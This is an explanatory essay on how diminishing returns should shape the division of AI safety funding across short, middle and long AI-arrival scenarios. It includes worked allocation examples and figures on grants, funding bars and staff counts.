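# Diminishing Returns When Funding Concentrates on One AI Scenario

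## What diminishing returns mean for work on AI scenarios

Diminishing returns means that as more money or labor goes to the same purpose, each additional unit achieves less than the one before. Economists first applied the idea to farms and factories, but it also applies to philanthropy. It matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, because people in the field must prepare for a future they can't foresee. AI might transform the world within three years or within twenty, and it might develop from today's language models or from something else. Work that would help in one of these futures may be nearly useless in another, so people who fund or choose research projects are also choosing which future to prepare for.

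Suppose a funder with a few million dollars to give has thought hard about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The funder puts a 60% chance on AI doing all AI research without human help within three years, and so leans toward projects that will produce results by then. Most other funders have looked at the same evidence, made a similar forecast and drawn the same conclusion, and their money has already gone to the strongest teams. Whether to join them depends on how much another dollar would still accomplish on these projects, which the forecast doesn't cover.

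### The value of the next dollar

A scenario is one way AI development could go, defined by features that change which work is useful. The feature people discuss most is when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If 2027 is right, detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are very valuable, and outreach to high-school students is worth little because they won't have started their careers. If 2045 is right, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and the slow work of building a safety community in China has time to produce results. If exactly the same projects were useful for two arrival dates, those dates would count as one scenario for a funder.

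Whether a scenario merits more funding depends on the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar. The average return on everything spent so far can be a poor guide to it. Suppose five successive grants of $1 million each did 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of good. The average is 6 units per million dollars, but the latest grant did only 2, and the next will probably do less.

A dollar spent on work that helps only if AI comes soon does nothing if AI comes late. Its expected good is therefore a simple product:

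expected good of the next dollar = probability of the scenario × good the dollar would do if the scenario came about

Suppose another million for short-timeline work would do 2 units of good, because other funders have taken the best projects, while another million for longer timelines would do 5. The funder gives the short scenario a 60% chance and the long one 40%, so the expected good is 1.2 units for the first grant and 2.0 for the second. The second grant is better even though the funder thinks its scenario is less likely. If the short-timeline million could do 4 units, its expected good would be 2.4, and the more popular short-timeline work would be the better choice. For projects that help in both scenarios, the funder adds the expected good from each. Forethought expects many projects to help in both, since research aimed at short timelines also trains people who can turn to other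 problems if AI comes later.

The second term in that product is leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a particular scenario comes about. Leverage depends on how much progress the effort produces and how valuable that progress is, and the value can also differ between scenarios. Forethought estimates that a future in which humanity avoids a takeover by AI is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Forethought adds that a slightly different model could easily reverse the ranking.

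A scenario's weight, w, is its probability times the value of a standard amount of progress in it. This combines everything that does not depend on spending. If progress is valued 40% more in the scenario where AI arrives later, the funder's odds of 60 to 40 become weights of 0.60 and 0.56, which are nearly equal. The expected good of the next dollar is w times the progress that dollar buys, and that progress shrinks as other people fund the scenario.

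### Why returns fall

Most causes show diminishing returns to funding, especially to funding from a single source, according to *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024), which describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose its causes. The simplest reason is that sensible funders take the best projects first. Oehlsen imagines a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and can fund malaria prevention in sub-Saharan Africa or cancer treatment in the United States. A year's preventive malaria medicine costs roughly $5 to $6.50 per child, so malaria comes first. As the budget grows, the grantmaker uses up the cheapest ways of saving a child from malaria and moves on to more expensive ones, until eventually cancer treatment is as good a use of the money as the remaining malaria work.

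This depends on how well the funder judges projects. When funders rank projects badly, some excellent ones remain unfunded, and returns fall more slowly than they would under a perfect ranking. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project that trained five people in its first cohort. The project became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes the funder's chief executive as saying that many of its most important grantees didn't look important at the start.

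More funding also raises pay, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of people who can do the work well changes slowly. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used American survey data to show that government research spending raises scientists' wages significantly, so a good part of the extra money buys the same labor at a higher price. In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers earn $200,000 each. The budget rises from $20 million to $30 million a year, but employers can find only ten more qualified people, and competition for staff raises everyone's pay to about $273,000. The 50% increase in funding has enlarged the workforce by only 10%, in effect costing $1 million per added researcher.

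Goolsbee's evidence is about scientists and engineers in general, and the supply of AI safety researchers may be more flexible than theirs, or less. Training programs can increase that supply over a few years. A short scenario doesn't allow that much time, which is partly why Forethought expects talent to run short before money does if AI research becomes automated by 2027.

Duplication also reduces the value of extra funding. If one team will finish a method for detecting deceptive AI systems in June, and a grant lets a rival team finish an equivalent method in April, the grant makes the method available only two months sooner. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) makes this point about research in general. Somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. Two months may be worth a lot if AI arrives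 in two years and almost nothing if it arrives in twenty. A second team can also catch the first one's mistakes, but a fifth team on the same question is harder to justify.

Adding people to a problem helps only up to a point, because some research has to happen in sequence. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested this might apply to work on catastrophic risks, referring to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on why adding programmers to a late project tends not to get it back on schedule. He was less certain of this effect than of the others he discussed.

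Finally, evaluators run out of time. Somebody has to read each proposal, talk to the applicants and judge whether the plan meets the funding bar, the lowest expected good per dollar a funder will accept. Three evaluators who can each investigate twenty grants a year will get through sixty, whether the budget is $60 million or $120 million. Hazell, who spent two and a half years making grants at Coefficient Giving, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, and regularly saw colleagues reject or delay plausibly good proposals because nobody had time to examine them. Luke Muehlhauser, also of Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that when the organization hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

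Both pieces are recruitment appeals, and readers pushed back. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that he could name five organizations able to put an extra $10 million to good use. He added that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has part-time evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of looking into applicants, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. Muehlhauser answered that a good group can be short of money because it wants to diversify its funders, because it is still waiting in the queue, or because its next project may do some good but not enough to meet the bar for funding.

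Anyone trying to measure returns needs to know why a proposal went unfunded. If it is still waiting for review, that suggests money could do more if there were more people to allocate it, and hiring evaluators would help. If it fell below the funding bar, the group has already used its best ideas, and more evaluators would only confirm this.

### Where the idea came from

The habit of asking who else is paying comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell listed a shortage of other strong philanthropists as one sign of a promising cause. Its example was a donor who avoids global health because the Gates Foundation is probably finding most of the best opportunities. GiveWell thought the donor was partly right, but added that when strong funders keep getting excellent results, there is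 some reason to think there is room for more of them. GiveWell (2013) was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low for their importance and tractability. It also warned that a lack of ready-made projects does not necessarily mean a lack of room for funding, since a funder's commitment to a cause can create projects.

In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky asked how important, tractable, and crowded each cause was. Crowdedness proved hard to assess, because a policy question might attract a great deal of academic research but hardly any work from think tanks. Effective altruists came to call the third criterion neglectedness and the whole list the ITN framework.

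Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the list into arithmetic later that year. As EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours went on to adopt that version. Three ratios multiply together:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

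The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The last ratio, neglectedness, is smaller in bigger fields. A million dollars enlarges a $10 million field by 10% but a $100 million field by only 1%, so if the other two ratios hold steady, the next dollar does a tenth as much good in the bigger field. But a tiny field may need several people before any of them can accomplish much, in which case returns rise for a while. For that reason, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed in 2022 to replace neglectedness with a broader factor that allows for constant or rising returns. They called it leverage, a word Forethought uses differently.

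Funding totals can also mislead if readers treat an average as a marginal figure. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis and receives about 100 times as much research money. Cancer research therefore gets about twelve times as much per death. That is a good reason to look closely at tuberculosis research, but it doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve in either field. Coefficient Giving now puts more weight on importance than it once did, and will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

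AI scenarios differ from diseases in that their deadlines are unknown. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that people see distant dangers less clearly, so early research may address the wrong problem or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work that enlarged or redirected the field could be worth ten times as much if done early. Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 or 2050, so he advised building up the field first and leaving most of the direct research for later decades.

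In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that only people already working on the problem can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many more will have the chance to prepare if it arrives late. Each person preparing for early AI therefore supplies a larger share of the total effort and, with diminishing returns, makes more difference. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, gave this as a possible reason to act as if timelines were short.

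### Likelihood and existing support

People often confuse the claim that a scenario is unlikely with the claim that it already has enough support. Either can be a reason to put money elsewhere, but a funder who thinks short-timeline work has all the money it can use may still expect AI to transform the world in 2028. The two claims also rest on different evidence. Funders can use forecasts and trends in AI capabilities to judge how likely a scenario is, and grant records, staff numbers and the quality of unfunded proposals to judge whether it has enough support.

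Cotton-Barratt gave each claim its own term. His model compares the value, v, of a little extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with the same work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that:

v(soon) ÷ v(later) = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [n(soon) ÷ n(later)] × [r(later) ÷ r(soon)]

Here p is the scenario's probability, and n is how relevant work done now will be, which tends to be higher for problems that arrive sooner. r is the total relevant effort the problem will receive before someone needs the solution, including effort still to come. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, early arrival is less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but the product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable.

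He put little weight on that figure, which assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Under the opposite assumption, where early effort keeps attracting more, the ratio fell to about 0.66, which favored the later scenario. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

This arithmetic can favor early or late scenarios, depending on how likely each is and how much support it already has. In 2015 the early scenario had little support, and Cotton-Barratt saw a social reason for that. If someone devotes a career to a possibility with a 1% chance, the work will look foolish in most of the other 99% of cases. The funder with the 60% forecast has the reverse problem, since the likely scenario is also popular and nobody looks foolish for joining in. A rise in a scenario's popularity can also cancel out a rise in its probability. Suppose that after seeing a striking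 new AI system, everyone doubles their estimate of the chance of early arrival from 30% to 60%, and spending on that scenario doubles in response. If doubled spending halves what the next dollar achieves, that dollar has the same expected value as before.

Estimating r is at least as hard as forecasting. Five of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed how many times more effort the later problem would receive, and their guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, work on the early scenario is worth less than half as much as work on the later one under the lowest guess, and about ten times as much under the highest.

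## The rule of equal marginal returns, with a worked example

Choosing between two grants takes one comparison. Dividing a whole budget is harder, because the best choice changes as the money goes out.

For the funder with the 60% forecast, another million dollars would do 1.2 units of expected good on short timelines and 2.0 on longer ones. Suppose the last million committed to short timelines also does about 1.2 units. If the funder can still move it to longer timelines, expected good rises by about 0.8 units. Each further million moved gains less, because it comes from a better short-timeline project and goes to a worse longer-timeline one. Once the last million on each side does the same expected good, perhaps 1.6 units, moving more gains nothing.

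At the best split, the last dollar does the same expected good in every scenario that gets money. Oehlsen describes Open Philanthropy applying this rule across causes. When staff believed a dollar would do more good in another cause, they moved it there, and they kept comparing until the marginal grants looked about equally good. The rule concerns only the last dollars, so total spending and average returns can still differ a great deal between scenarios.

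### The rule in symbols

Write x for the total spending on a scenario and w, as before, for its weight. In a simple model, the expected good of the next dollar is

w × x^(−η)

The curvature, η (eta), measures how fast returns fall as spending grows. Doubling the spending cuts the value of the next dollar by about 29% if η = 0.5, by 50% if η = 1, and by 75% if η = 2.

At the best split this quantity is the same in every scenario:

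w₁ × x₁^(−η) = w₂ × x₂^(−η) = w₃ × x₃^(−η) = λ

Here λ (lambda) is the value of the last dollar. It is also the good that one more dollar in the total budget would do, which economists call the shadow price of the budget. Solving for x gives

x = (w ÷ λ)^(1/η)

Since λ is the same for every scenario, spending on each scenario is proportional to w^(1/η), where w is its weight. A scenario's share of total spending is its w^(1/η) divided by the sum of w^(1/η) over all scenarios.

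The same derivation applies outside philanthropy. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses the same condition to divide a budget among the phases of a job that language models carry out, and *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (Patriksson and Strömberg, 2015) lists search theory, stratified sampling and inventory systems among the areas where the same problem arises. But the derivation requires marginal returns to fall at every level of funding. If they rise at first, as they can in a very small field, a split with equal marginal returns can be the worst one available.

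### Dividing $1,000 million among three scenarios

Suppose a field has $1,000 million to divide among three scenarios. AI arrives early (within five years), in the middle (five to fifteen years) or late (after that), and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The best split, in millions of dollars, depends on the curvature:

| Curvature | Early (w = 0.6) | Middle (w = 0.3) | Late (w = 0.1) |
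|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 783 | 196 | 22 |
| η = 1 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| η = 2 | 473 | 334 | 193 |

With η = 1, each scenario's share of the money is proportional to its weight. With η = 0.5, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights (0.36, 0.09 and 0.01), so early arrival gets 36 times as much as late arrival. Returns fall so slowly in this case that early-arrival work remains the better buy until it has received far more than the rest. With η = 2, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights, and early arrival gets only about two and a half times as much as late arrival. If returns didn't fall at all, all the money should go to early arrival, and if they fell extremely fast, the best split would be close to equal thirds.

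Cotton-Barratt used η = 1 for AI safety, reasoning that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The rest of this example uses η = 1 unless stated otherwise. Here, one unit of good is the amount that the last million does in each scenario at the 600/300/100 split.

Now suppose enthusiasm for the early scenario raises its funding to $2,000 million, while the middle and late scenarios stay at $300 million and $100 million. Funding for a field sometimes grows this quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

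In the flooded field, the next million for early arrival does 0.3 units of good. The next million for either the middle or the late scenario still does 1 unit, or 3.3 times as much. Early arrival has twice the weight of the middle scenario but nearly seven times the money. New money should therefore go only to the middle and late scenarios until they reach $1,000 million and $333 million respectively, which takes another $700 million and $233 million, or $933 million in all. The three totals are then back in the ratio 60:30:10, and further money should follow the weights again.

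When η = 1, total progress grows with the logarithm of spending, so one can calculate how much money, divided well, would have achieved the same result as the flooded field's $2,400 million. The answer is about $2,060 million. The field is much better off than it was with $1,000 million, but the lopsided split has cost it the equivalent of about $340 million.

These conclusions are sensitive to the curvature, η. With the same flooded totals and η = 2, the next dollar does 22 times as much good in the middle scenario as in the early one, and 67 times as much in the late scenario as in the early one. With η = 0.5, it does 1.3 times as much good in the middle scenario as in the early one, and only about three-quarters as much in the late scenario. Whether the late scenario is neglected therefore depends on how fast returns fall, as well as on the fact that it has a twentieth of the money.

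### When a scenario should get nothing

In the formula w × x^(−η), the value of the next dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that every scenario with any weight should get some money. But the first dollar spent on a real problem does only a finite amount of good, which may be less than the last dollar does elsewhere.

Search theory, which Bernard Koopman began developing in the 1940s, deals with this properly. Hong (2022), *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, describes how to search for something that isn't moving, such as a sunken ship. For each spot on the map, the searchers multiply the probability that the ship is there by how much a little more searching would raise the chance of detecting it if it is there. They start where this product is highest and accept lower values until they run out of effort. They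 never search a spot where the product starts out below the lowest value they accept. With more effort available, they accept lower values and search more spots.

The same can happen with AI scenarios. Suppose each scenario will get $50 million worth of useful work whatever the funders do, perhaps as a by-product of commercial research. With η = 1, the next dollar's value is then proportional to w ÷ (x + 50), with x in millions. The best split of $1,000 million becomes $640 million for early arrival, $295 million for the middle and $65 million for late arrival, and the last million does about 0.87 units of good in each. Now suppose there is a fourth scenario, with a weight of 0.03, in which advanced AI comes from simulating human brains. Its first million would do only 0.6 units of good, so it should get nothing. If the budget grew past roughly $1,520 million, the last million in the other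 scenarios would do less than 0.6 units, and work on brain simulation should then get some funding.

Hong also points out that if the budget is unexpectedly cut halfway through a search done in this order, the effort already spent was still the best use of the smaller budget. The same is true for a funder who always gives the next dollar to the project with the highest marginal return, as long as the estimates hold up and each project is useful on its own. This helps when nobody knows how much money will be available in a few years.

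### One donor and the whole field

The field as a whole should fund all three scenarios, but most individual donors should fund only one. If the late scenario in the flooded field had $90 million instead of $100 million, its next million would do 1.11 units of good, compared with 1 unit for the middle scenario. The late scenario would stay ahead until it had received another $10 million. Someone with $100,000 to give should therefore give it all to the late scenario, because the first $50,000 would barely change how much good the next $50,000 could do there. A foundation with $100 million should give the first $10 million to the late scenario to close the gap, then divide the remaining $90 million by weight, with $67.5 million for the middle scenario and $22.5 million for the late one.

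The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* traces the argument for giving to a single charity to a 1997 *Slate* article by Steven Landsburg. The argument applies to donors who only want to maximize the expected value of their gifts. The main exception is when the donation is so large, or the charity so small, that returns fall noticeably as the money arrives. A contributor to a discussion on GiveWell's blog described the method as finding the use of one dollar that does the most marginal good, then repeating this for the next dollar. For a small donor, the best use will usually be the same each time.

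Whether a donor counts as small depends on how much funding the scenario already has. A gift of $1 million lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.3% in a scenario that already has $300 million, but by a third in one that has only $2 million. Gifts can easily have this larger effect in neglected AI scenarios, where a moderately wealthy person could be the largest funder.

Donors can also collectively overfund a scenario. If a thousand people with $100,000 each see the same figures and all give to the late scenario, they bring its total to $190 million. Its next million then produces 0.53 units, about half as much as the next million for the middle scenario. Each donor made a reasonable choice given what they knew, but some of them should have given elsewhere once the first $10 million had arrived.

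A researcher choosing a career has a similar problem, since one person can rarely specialize in several futures at once. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the field might need a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at early and late AI, instead of one strategy meant to handle both well. He also concluded that the two were close enough in value that an unusually good opportunity in one would be better than a typical opportunity in the other. When marginal returns are close, people should probably focus more on finding a good project than on picking the right scenario.

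### Equal shares and hedging

The rule equalizes the good done by the last dollar in each scenario, which is different from giving each scenario the same amount. If the $1,000 million were split into equal thirds, the last million would do 1.8 units of good in the early scenario, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.3 in the late one. A dollar moved from the late scenario to the early one would therefore do six times as much good. The equal split achieves only as much good as $820 million divided according to the rule.

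The equal-margins rule also differs from hedging, in which someone who dislikes risk spreads money to avoid a bad outcome. The EA Forum's article lists hedging among the reasons for giving to several charities, since it reduces the chance that a donor's gifts achieve little or nothing, an outcome that can demoralize even people who don't mind risk in principle. A hedger would divide the money even if returns never fell, whereas a funder following the equal-margins rule would then put everything into the scenario with the highest weight.

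The difference is easiest to see in the flooded field. Suppose a cautious foundation wants its own $50 million to be useful whenever AI arrives, so it splits the money in proportion to the scenarios' weights: $30 million for early arrival, $15 million for the middle scenario and $5 million for the late one. With η = 1, that does about 28 units of good. If it instead gave nothing to early arrival, $37.5 million to the middle scenario and $12.5 million to the late one, it would do about 47. Its own grants would then be of no use if AI came early, but the world could still draw on $2,000 million of work that other funders had paid for.

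The argument for hedging is better when people are unsure how to judge what is good at all. In Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), chief executive Alexander Berger saw some extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants alongside Coefficient Giving's own riskier ones, even if GiveWell's were slightly less cost-effective. His co-author disagreed because he thought the comparison of returns already captured these benefits. Both accepted equal marginal returns as the biggest single reason for the size of the grant.

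### How a funding bar applies the rule

No foundation can work out a weight and a curvature for every possible grant, but it can approximate the best split by using a funding bar as an estimate of λ. If every team approves the grants above the bar and rejects the rest, the last dollar each team spends does about the same good, and nobody has to decide the totals in advance.

In the three-scenario example, if the bar were 0.8 units per million dollars, funders would stop at $750 million for the early scenario, $375 million for the middle one and $125 million for the late one. These amounts total $1,250 million, so funders with only $1,000 million between them would have to raise the bar to 1. With $2,000 million, they could lower it to 0.5.

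Real funders find the level by trial and error. Oehlsen explains that Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the return on its least cost-effective dollar and made a grant only if it expected the grant to do better. Otherwise it saved the money for a better opportunity, and if it repeatedly found too few good grants, it lowered the return it required.

Comparing marginal returns requires a common unit. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines 1x as the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a year of healthy life at 100,000 of these units. A 2,000x grant therefore buys a healthy year for every $50. The funding bar applies to expected value, so a near-certain 3,000x grant and a 10% chance of 30,000x count the same. In one worked example, a $350,000 grant to develop a portable scanner for lead in paint comes out at around 6,500x, which would easily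 pass any recent bar. A change in the bar affects grants with lower returns, such as a 1,500x project that would fail at 2,000x and pass at 1,000x.

### The bars that fell in 2026

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both lowered their bars for global health in 2026 as they expected more money. GiveWell (2026) compares programs with a benchmark based on giving cash to people living on about $2.15 a day. It sets its bar at the level where it expects to have enough money for every program above it. In August 2024, GiveWell required its top charities to do 8 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, and other programs 10 times as much. By May 2026 the bar was 6 times the benchmark. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the bar had been 8 until earlier that year, and that lowering it might allow around $90 million in grants GiveWell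 wouldn't otherwise have made. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so most of its growth is in programs that would also have passed the old bar.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), published in July, announced a bigger cut, which would lower the organization's bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, its level in 2022–23. On the same day, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. It did this mainly because it expected much more money in future from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If good opportunities will be harder to find once that money arrives, it makes sense to spend more now.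 But Coefficient Giving warned that the money depends on the value of some very volatile assets and might never arrive.

The two bars use different units, but Coefficient Giving has published a conversion. In GiveWell's units, Coefficient Giving's bar fell from about 9 to about 4.5, while GiveWell's fell from 8 to 6. So in July, moving a dollar from Coefficient Giving's weakest global health grants to GiveWell's weakest would have done about a third more good. Coefficient Giving acknowledged the gap and described the $1 billion as a move toward equal bars. It said that if GiveWell's bar didn't fall further, it would consider raising its own or sending GiveWell more money.

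The size of this gap is uncertain because the conversion is partly guesswork. When the two organizations assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. A similar exercise in 2022 found a difference of only 27%. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sides' views and revised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's impact comes through health. Together, these changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. Under the old conversion, the 1,000x bar would be about 6.5 in GiveWell's units, slightly above GiveWell's own bar. The gap is small enough that a reasonable change in assumptions could close or reverse it.

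Halving the bar can go with nearly six times as much funding for GiveWell because GiveWell's returns fall slowly as spending grows. Coefficient Giving explains that they fall more slowly than its own, partly because of the kinds of programs GiveWell supports and partly because GiveWell has many other donors. Under the formula for x, halving the bar doubles the best total spending when η = 1 but quadruples it when η = 0.5. The other donors make one funder's contribution change even more. Suppose a set of programs should grow from $400 million to $800 million, and other donors give $300 million either way. The funder making up the difference must increase its contribution from $100 million to $500 million, five times as much, although the total has only doubled.

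A bar can also stay high as money grows if staff find better grants. Good Ventures' assets rose by roughly half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, but Coefficient Giving lowered its bar only from about 2,100x to 2,000x, partly because its staff had found more cost-effective grants through new programs. GiveWell's research team also grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. Using changes in these bars to infer how fast returns fall would require separating the effects of extra money and extra searching.

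These figures are all for global health, where evaluators can count deaths and changes in income. Coefficient Giving says similar principles guide its other work, but its methods are most developed there. In AI safety, it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, even as its spending passes $1 billion a year. So it has some kind of funding bar, but without a unit like the healthy year, it is hard to check whether the bar is the same for every scenario. Grantmakers could be rejecting good proposals for both short and long timelines while still accepting weaker ones for the scenario they find more urgent.

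## Counting the money and people each scenario already has

Using the formula w × x^(−η) requires a figure for x, the total spending on a scenario, and nobody seems to publish one for AI scenarios. Funders usually sort their grants by topic, such as security or policy, and companies seldom separate safety research from the rest of their payroll. To find out how much is already spent on preparing for AI within five years, a funder has to estimate the total from grant announcements, staff counts and guesses.

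### How to build the count

The first step is to list everyone who pays for relevant work, including philanthropic funders, AI companies and governments. Each dollar should be counted once. If a foundation pays for a training program, the list can include the foundation's grant or the program's budget, but not both. Staff counts help estimate spending when no budget is available, but salaries shouldn't be added to a known budget, which already includes them.

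The next step is to convert announced sums into yearly spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. The totals are similar, but Redwood's grant comes to roughly $35 million a year and Epoch's to roughly $23 million.

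The next step, and the hardest, is judging how much each project would help in each scenario. A workable scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the project would be as useful as one of the same cost designed for that scenario. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AI arrives very soon, so it might get 0.9 for early arrival. Work on US government policy matters for almost any arrival date. Recruiting newcomers to the field would score low for early arrival and higher for late arrival.

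These fractions don't have to add up to 1. Suppose funders spend $10 million on a research tool that would be equally useful whether AI came early or late, and another $10 million on emergency plans that would help only if it came early. The early scenario has $20 million of relevant work and the late one has $10 million, because the whole tool will be available in either case. If we split the tool's cost evenly so that the two totals added up to the $20 million spent, the scenarios would have $15 million and $5 million, and the late one would seem to have a third as much as the early one instead of half.

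The count also has to include work that people will do later, before anyone needs the results. Suppose relevant spending stays at $500 million a year. Total spending on preparation would be $1.5 billion if AI arrives in three years and $7.5 billion, or five times as much, if it arrives in fifteen. If spending grows by 10% a year, the ratio is almost ten, and with 20% growth it is nearly twenty. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave a median guess of ten for a similar ratio. The number of technical AI safety staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, but the field started from almost nothing, and that rate may not last.

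Money that donors have promised but not yet given needs a discount. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly contribution = pledged assets × share paid out each year × chance that the pledge holds × share that goes to AI safety

Money counts toward a scenario only if researchers can spend it before AI arrives, so the same pledge may add a lot to a scenario where AI arrives late and nothing to one where it arrives early.

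### Grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving has published the clearest figures. Its AI safety commitments doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. A few very large grants now make a big difference to the total. The largest, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is nearly as much as its total AI safety commitments for 2024.

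When a funder is growing this fast, it commits much more each year than it pays out. If every grant paid out half in the year of the decision and half in the next, grantees would have received about $260 million in 2025 and would receive about $675 million in 2026. Their income would rise to $1 billion in 2027 even if new commitments stayed at their 2026 level. This correction is rough because payment schedules differ from grant to grant, but it lowers the headline figure for 2026 by about a third.

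Only part of the money pays for technical research. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The 2025 amount is less than half of the $351 million. The rest includes fieldbuilding, which would score lower for early arrival.

The same letter shows how hard it is to forecast spending even a few months ahead. In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, since some teams would be setting up organizations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Later in the year, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its commitments. A forecast based on the March warning would have been too low by several hundred million dollars.

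Coefficient Giving has one team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. It says its other AI teams cover particular themes and hedge across timelines, but it gave no figure for how much money goes through each team. A breakdown by team would help somewhat, but a team that hedges can still make grants that pay off only by 2028, and the short-timelines team could fund an organization that remains useful for decades. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even under long timelines. That is a reason not to count the whole $1 billion as money for early arrival, although work worth doing under long timelines can still be much less useful there than work designed for them.

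### People at companies and in government

In September 2025, organizations focused on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Among the technical staff, roughly 120 were at organizations that mainly do interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and about 100 at organizations that mainly test what models can do and how they behave. Fewer than ten were at organizations that specialize in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

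These figures come from sorting whole organizations into categories, so they are a rough guide to what individual people do. All 40 technical staff counted at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, fall under interpretability. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at the company, working on subjects from oversight of stronger models to the welfare of the models.

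The staff numbers for individual organizations can be too low or too high. The count lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a staff member there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of them do work specifically relevant to transformative AI. The count also omits several Chinese institutes and many academics who do safety research but don't call it that.

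A bigger uncertainty is what to count as safety work. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a language model's behavior by optimizing its outputs. Most of them belong to the teams that turn raw models into products, and adding those teams to the 600 technical staff would nearly double the count. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, which means trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

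Whether to count the company teams that make AI products follow instructions depends on the scenario. If transformative AI arrives soon and descends from today's language models, the teams' methods may also help control much more capable systems, so they should count for something even if their employers pay them mainly to improve a product. If it arrives in twenty years and works differently, most of their work may be irrelevant. Any count by arrival date therefore depends partly on the share of safety research that concerns language models, which a later section examines.

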